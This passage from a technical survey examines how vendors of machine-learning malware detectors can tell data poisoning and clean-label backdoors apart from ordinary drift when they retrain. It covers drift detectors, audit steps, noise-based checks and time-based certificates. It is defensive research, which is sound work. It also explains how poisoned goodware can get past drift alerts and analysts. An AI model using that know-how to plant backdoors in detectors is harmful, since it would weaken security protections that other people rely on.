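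The results should include the cost per file, the share of each kind of poison that the checkers missed, and the share of rare goodware that they rejected. Confirming a low error rate requires a large sample. To show with 95% confidence that fewer than one accepted file in 1,000 is poisoned, the researchers would have to examine about 3,000 accepted files and find no poison.

They could then run PBP and Selective Amnesia with 500, 5,000 and 30,000 of the accepted files, and measure attack success and false alarms on malware data. If 500 files from publishers were enough, most vendors could build a reference set. If the defences needed 30,000 files, or failed with two or three poisoned files per 1,000, the objection from 2024 would be right for all but the largest companies.

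## Can an audit of a retrained detector tell poisoning from ordinary change?

An audit can often show that a retrained detector behaves differently from the old one, and sometimes which files caused the change. It can't show from the detector's behaviour alone whether an attacker planted those files, because new, legitimate software can change the detector in the same way. Vendors still have to retrain, because an old detector gradually stops recognising new malware.

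### How quickly detectors age

To measure how a detector ages, researchers must train it on older files and test it on newer ones. If they split the files at random, the detector learns from some files newer than those it is tested on, which hides the drift. In 2019, Pendlebury and colleagues published TESSERACT, a framework with rules for time-aware testing and for keeping a realistic share of malware in the test set.

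In *LAMDA*, Haque, Hossain and colleagues (2025) trained detectors on Android apps from 2013 and 2014 and tested them, without updates, on apps from as late as 2025. The table shows the averages for LightGBM.

| Test apps | F1 score | Malware missed | Goodware wrongly flagged |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2013–2014, months kept out of training | 97.5% | 1.7% | 2.7% |
| 2016–2017 | 59.5% | 50.5% | 1.9% |
| 2018–2025 | 47.2% | 64.1% | 1.3% |

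F1 scores fell sharply between 2016 and 2017, recovered from 2019 to 2022, and fell again between 2023 and 2024. Malware was scarce in the data for 2017 and from 2023 on. Scarcity alone lowers the F1 score, but it doesn't affect the share of malware missed. No vendor would leave a detector unchanged for a decade, so the losses between two ordinary updates should be far smaller.

In a 12-week test by Joyce and colleagues, the area under the precision-recall curve (1 for a perfect detector) was 0.997 for the whole test set and 0.899 for new malware families. Part of that gap arises because there were only 2,709 files from new families, compared with 303,000 harmless files. A vendor could probably delay a suspicious update for a few weeks, though new families would pose some risk during the delay.

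### What drift detectors flag

A popular new installer kit and a clean-label backdoor can both add a dense group of unfamiliar goodware to the training set. Drift detectors find these files, but they measure only how unusual a file is, which doesn't distinguish the backdoor from the installer kit.

*Transcending TRANSCEND* (Barbero, Pendlebury and colleagues, 2020) introduced Transcendent, which checks whether a file fits the class that the malware detector has chosen for it. With Drebin's linear model, files close to the decision boundary count as poor fits. The file's credibility is the share of known files in that class that fit as badly or worse. For example, if the detector calls a new file benign and 30 of 1,000 known goodware files fit as badly or worse, the new file's credibility is 0.03. If the credibility is below a threshold, Transcendent rejects the verdict, and the vendor can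 quarantine the file for an analyst.

The thresholds come from a search that makes the accepted verdicts as accurate as possible while rejecting fewer than 15% of all verdicts. Labeling the rejected files can still be a lot of work. Barbero and colleagues cite an estimate that an average company can label 80 samples a day. At a 15% rejection rate, about 530 new files a day would produce that many rejections.

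CADE, by Yang, Guo and colleagues, uses a neural network called a contrastive autoencoder. The network compresses each feature vector into a few numbers, from which it must be able to rebuild the original. Training also pulls files of the same class together and pushes different classes apart. CADE then measures a new file's distance d from the centre of each class and computes

A = |d − m| / MAD,

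where m is the median distance for known files in that class and MAD measures how much their distances typically vary. If m is 2.0, MAD is 0.5 and the new file is 4.5 from the centre, A is 5. CADE flags a file if A is above 3.5 for every class.

In a test on a security company's Windows malware, CADE learned 10 families and detected files from 160 unseen ones with an F1 score of 0.95. But its designers focused on new classes, such as new malware families, whereas new goodware is a change within an existing class. CADE can also list the features that make a file unusual, but these might be the trigger in a poisoned file or traces of a new installer in an unpoisoned one.

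A drift alert can even help poisoned samples get into the training set. Vendors may have analysts label the most unusual files and then add those files to the next training set, and the analysts will correctly label poisoned goodware as benign.

Yang, Lie and Papernot (2026) tested this kind of retraining on Windows and Android data in *Empirical Analysis of Evasion and Poisoning Against Malware Data Drift Detection*. In their experiments, an analyst examined the 500 most unusual of one month's 6,212 Windows programs or 4,103 Android apps. An attack succeeded only if the malware got past the detector and was not among those 500.

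Adding more poison sometimes made the attack less successful. CADE's autoencoder had to reconstruct many different poisoned files and could not fit them all near the centre of the benign class, so it placed files with the trigger further out, where CADE was more likely to flag them. Drift detection may therefore give some protection against large attacks, but this effect offers little against small ones.

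That protection comes from a second model that learns differently from the malware detector. According to *Going Proactive and Explanatory Against Malware Concept Drift* (2024), this separation is also a weakness, because an independent autoencoder can miss patterns the detector depends on.

### Drift detection in a poisoned stream

In *Adversarial Concept Drift Detection under Poisoning Attacks for Robust Data Stream Mining*, Korycki and Krawczyk (2020) studied attackers who imitate drift to make a system adapt when it shouldn't, or to stop it adapting when it should. They used 12 data streams, six artificial and six real, including network intrusions and attacks by hijacked household devices, but none contained malware files.

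In one experiment, they mislabeled 5% to 25% of the samples. In the other, they inserted 10 to 100 artificial groups of 250 samples, each forming a consistent pattern like that of real drift. They compared five standard drift detectors with their own, which learns to rebuild recent data and signals drift when the trend in its errors changes. To resist poison, their detector limits the influence of extreme samples and models noise separately.

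Their detector was the most robust on all 12 streams in both experiments. On the network intrusion data, it scored 0.83 for robustness against wrong labels, compared with 0.69 for the best standard detector. Against the artificial groups, the scores were 0.76 and 0.47. The paper's formula defines this score as a loss, but higher values rank as better in its results. The standard detectors did worse against the artificial groups than against wrong labels on every stream, which suggests that a consistent false pattern is harder to resist than scattered errors.

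These attacks aimed to reduce overall accuracy, so the results don't carry over easily to backdoors. Korycki and Krawczyk also expect real drift to become more common over time, while poison stays rare and may come in bursts. But a little-used installer would also stay rare, and a patient attacker could add poison gradually.

### A retraining audit, step by step

A vendor can still learn a lot by comparing the new detector with the old one before release. The table lists the steps in a sensible order.

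| Step | Poison it can catch | Poison it misses |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Compare both detectors on a frozen test set | poison that damages ordinary detection | backdoors |
| 2. Compare recall for each malware family | mislabelled malware from a family in the test set | backdoors, including family-selective ones |
| 3. Retrain without the newest batch or one source | poison confined to that batch or source, if the vendor has malware that it affects | poison spread over several batches or sources |
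| 4. Compare feature importance | triggers that use features the old detector largely ignored | triggers that use features which were already important or stay unimportant |
| 5. Remove groups of files and inspect those that change verdicts | poison in a cluster with fixed trigger values | scattered files and varying triggers |
| 6. Roll back to the old detector | poison that arrived after the old detector's training | poison already in the old detector |

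The vendor should list every file in a frozen test set whose verdict has changed, because two detectors with the same accuracy can make different mistakes. If each misclassifies 2% of 100,000 files, they may disagree on as many as 4,000. But the test can't reveal a backdoor unless some of the files contain the trigger. Yudin and colleagues trained 12 backdoored models that scored 97.2% to 99.99% on ordinary test data, yet the attacks on them succeeded 59% to 86% of the time.

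Chow et al. (2023) use explanations to study how individual malware families contribute to a detector's performance over time, an approach known as drift forensics. An audit uses a frozen set of files, so a fall in a family's recall must come from the new training data or from chance. Chance is a serious problem for small families. Of the 6,787 families in EMBER2024, 3,124 have five files or fewer, so a single changed verdict in one of them would move its recall by at least 20 percentage points. A vendor that tests 400 families and accepts a 5% risk of a false alarm for each should expect about 20 false alarms in every clean update.

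Retraining the detector without a particular batch or source works best when the vendor already has a suspicious case, such as malware that the old detector caught and the new one misses. Without such a case, the vendor may see no difference to investigate. If a detector trained without the newest batch catches the malware again, that batch is probably responsible. The vendor should also remove random sets of the same size for comparison, because any change to the training data can flip a few verdicts. Even a clear result doesn't prove an attack, since ordinary goodware can also make a detector miss malware that resembles it.

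A sudden increase in the importance of a few features can point to a trigger, but importance also changes a lot without an attack. In the Android data, Haque and colleagues compared the 100 most important features from one month to the next. The Jaccard distance between the lists (0 if identical, 1 if they have nothing in common) was usually close to 0.9, which means they shared only about 18 features. Some of this may be noise, because each month's list came from just 100 test apps. A vendor would have to know how much the list changed in earlier updates before treating a new change as suspicious.

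Removing single files, as RONI does, would reveal little, so the vendor should cluster the new goodware and remove one cluster at a time. It can then copy a suspicious cluster's shared values into known malware, as MDR does, and score the altered malware with both the old and new detectors. If only the new detector classifies it as benign, that detector has learned a dangerous shortcut. This is the only step that gives the vendor files that contain a likely trigger, although some of the altered feature vectors may not correspond to working programs.

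To roll back an update, the vendor needs to have kept the old detector and its training set. Rolling back helps only if the old detector is clean. It limits the damage while analysts investigate, but customers lose any improvement the update made in detecting new malware.

### Using noise to separate poison from drift

Yudin and colleagues tried to tell backdoored samples from drifting ones by adding noise and watching how a poisoned model's score changed. A vendor could use this check to audit a retrained detector before releasing it.

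The check replaces a sample's most important features with values from a random sample of another class. It does this many times and averages the model's malware score, using the raw number before the model converts it to a probability. It then calculates

change = 100 × |average score with noise − score without noise| / |score without noise|.

For example, if the score rises from −4 to 5, the change is 225%. The change should be largest for triggered samples, because the noise disrupts the trigger.

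In the first experiment, the team turned network traffic into small greyscale images and poisoned 5% of the harmless training samples. They simulated drift by leaving one application out of training. When that application was Gmail, replacing 100 features changed the scores of poisoned samples by about 225%, those of Gmail samples by about 150%, and those of familiar samples by 25% to 75%. Across the models tested, the best cut-off was between 140% and 160%. The average Gmail sample falls in that range, so a vendor would probably have to accept many false alarms on new software. Results were better when the team instead left out traffic from the Tinba botnet, because noise changed its scores about as much as those of familiar traffic.

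The second experiment used 152,188 Android apps, with small malware families left out of training to represent drift. The scores of poisoned apps again changed most on average, followed by those of drifting apps, but the study gives no detection rate. CADE could not separate the two groups because both were scattered throughout its compressed space.

An earlier noise-based detector, DUBIOUS, caught 96% of poisoned network samples but had an overall error rate of 32%, mostly from false alarms. The error rate rose to 72% when the team tested it with the unfamiliar Gmail traffic, so a method that finds poison in familiar data can evidently fail when the data changes.

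All the drifting apps in the Android test were malware, but an audit has to separate poisoned goodware from new goodware. That is probably harder, because poisoned goodware still looks benign without its trigger.

### Certificates based on time

*Temporal Robustness against Data Poisoning* (Wang and Feizi, 2023) proposes certificates based on when an attack happened instead of how many files it used. It describes an attack by its earliness, the time from the first poisoned sample to the end of data collection, and its duration, the time from the first poisoned sample to the last. If a vendor collects data through December and an attacker uploads files from August through October, the earliness is five months and the duration is three, counting the first and last months.

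Their method, temporal aggregation, trains one new model in each period and lets the latest k models vote. Each model learns only from the last n periods. With n = 1 and monthly updates, poison that first arrived in the last τ months can affect only the newest τ models. A malicious verdict is therefore safe if, among the older models,

malicious votes ≥ benign votes + τ + 1.

The 1 is there because a tie counts as benign. Suppose 24 models vote 21 to 3 for "malicious", and the three benign votes come from the oldest models. If the attack began eight months ago, the 16 older models still vote 13 to 3. Even if all eight newer models switched to "benign", the vote would still be 13 to 11 for "malicious". After nine months of poisoning, the vote could be tied at 12 to 12, and the malware would be labeled benign.

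The duration certificate works similarly, except that the affected models can be anywhere in the sequence. Poison that lasts τ months can affect up to τ + n − 1 models. In the example, n = 1 allows a duration of eight months, but n = 3 allows only six, because each poisoned month is in the training data of three models.

Wang and Feizi tested the method on 191,939 news headlines, which a model had to sort into 41 categories. With 24 monthly models, the method could certify a sizeable share of the predictions against attacks that began up to 8 to 11 months earlier, or lasted up to 6 to 9 months. Accuracy fell only slightly, but the task was hard, and the best single model was right 54% of the time. No one seems to have tested the method on malware.

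The method would suit malware data in some ways. At EMBER2024's rate of collection, each monthly model could train on about 200,000 files, so it wouldn't face the shortage of data that limits Deep Partition Aggregation. The vendor could date each file by when VirusTotal first received it, because an attacker can't backdate that as they can the compilation date inside a program. The method's certificate, like Deep Partition Aggregation's, doesn't cover the trigger's effect on the malware itself.

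More seriously, the vote also delays learning about new malware. If older models don't recognise a new family, it will take 13 months for a majority of 24 monthly models to have trained on it. Weekly models would reduce the delay to 13 weeks, but even a unanimous vote could then certify a malicious verdict against only 11 weeks of poison.

### One cluster with two explanations

Suppose a new training set of 600,000 files includes 600 unfamiliar programs that are all labelled benign and share the same rare combination of header values. They might come from a new installer kit, or an attacker might have altered 600 existing programs to plant a backdoor.

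| Observation | New installer kit | Altered programs |
|---|---|---|
| CADE flags the files | likely | likely |
| The shared values become more important to the detector | likely | likely |
| The new detector passes known malware with the shared values | possible | likely |
| Removing the files reverses those verdicts | likely, if there are any | likely |
| Copies obtained directly from the publishers have the shared values | yes | no |

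To tell the two explanations apart, the vendor could download the same versions of 20 of the programs from their publishers. If the installer kit caused the unusual values, these copies should match the files in the training set. If an attacker altered the programs, these copies won't have the unusual values.

There are innocent exceptions, such as a download site that repackages programs from many publishers with its own installer. The vendor could check this by downloading a few programs from that site. It could also look at the Rich header, a record of the tools used to build many Windows programs, and at digital signatures, which normally stop being valid when someone alters a signed file. Joyce and colleagues added features for both to EMBER2024, but the vendor would need to examine the files themselves, because a feature vector doesn't show whether a program matches its publisher's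 copy.

This test doesn't work if the attacker wrote the programs, or if they are custom software with no public copy. The vendor would then have to rely on source records, which may not settle the question either. It could still leave the 600 files out of training if the new detector passes known malware with the shared values, because even a legitimate installer could teach the detector a shortcut that malware authors might exploit. Leaving the files out would cause more false alarms on programs built with the kit, at least until the vendor can confirm where they came from.
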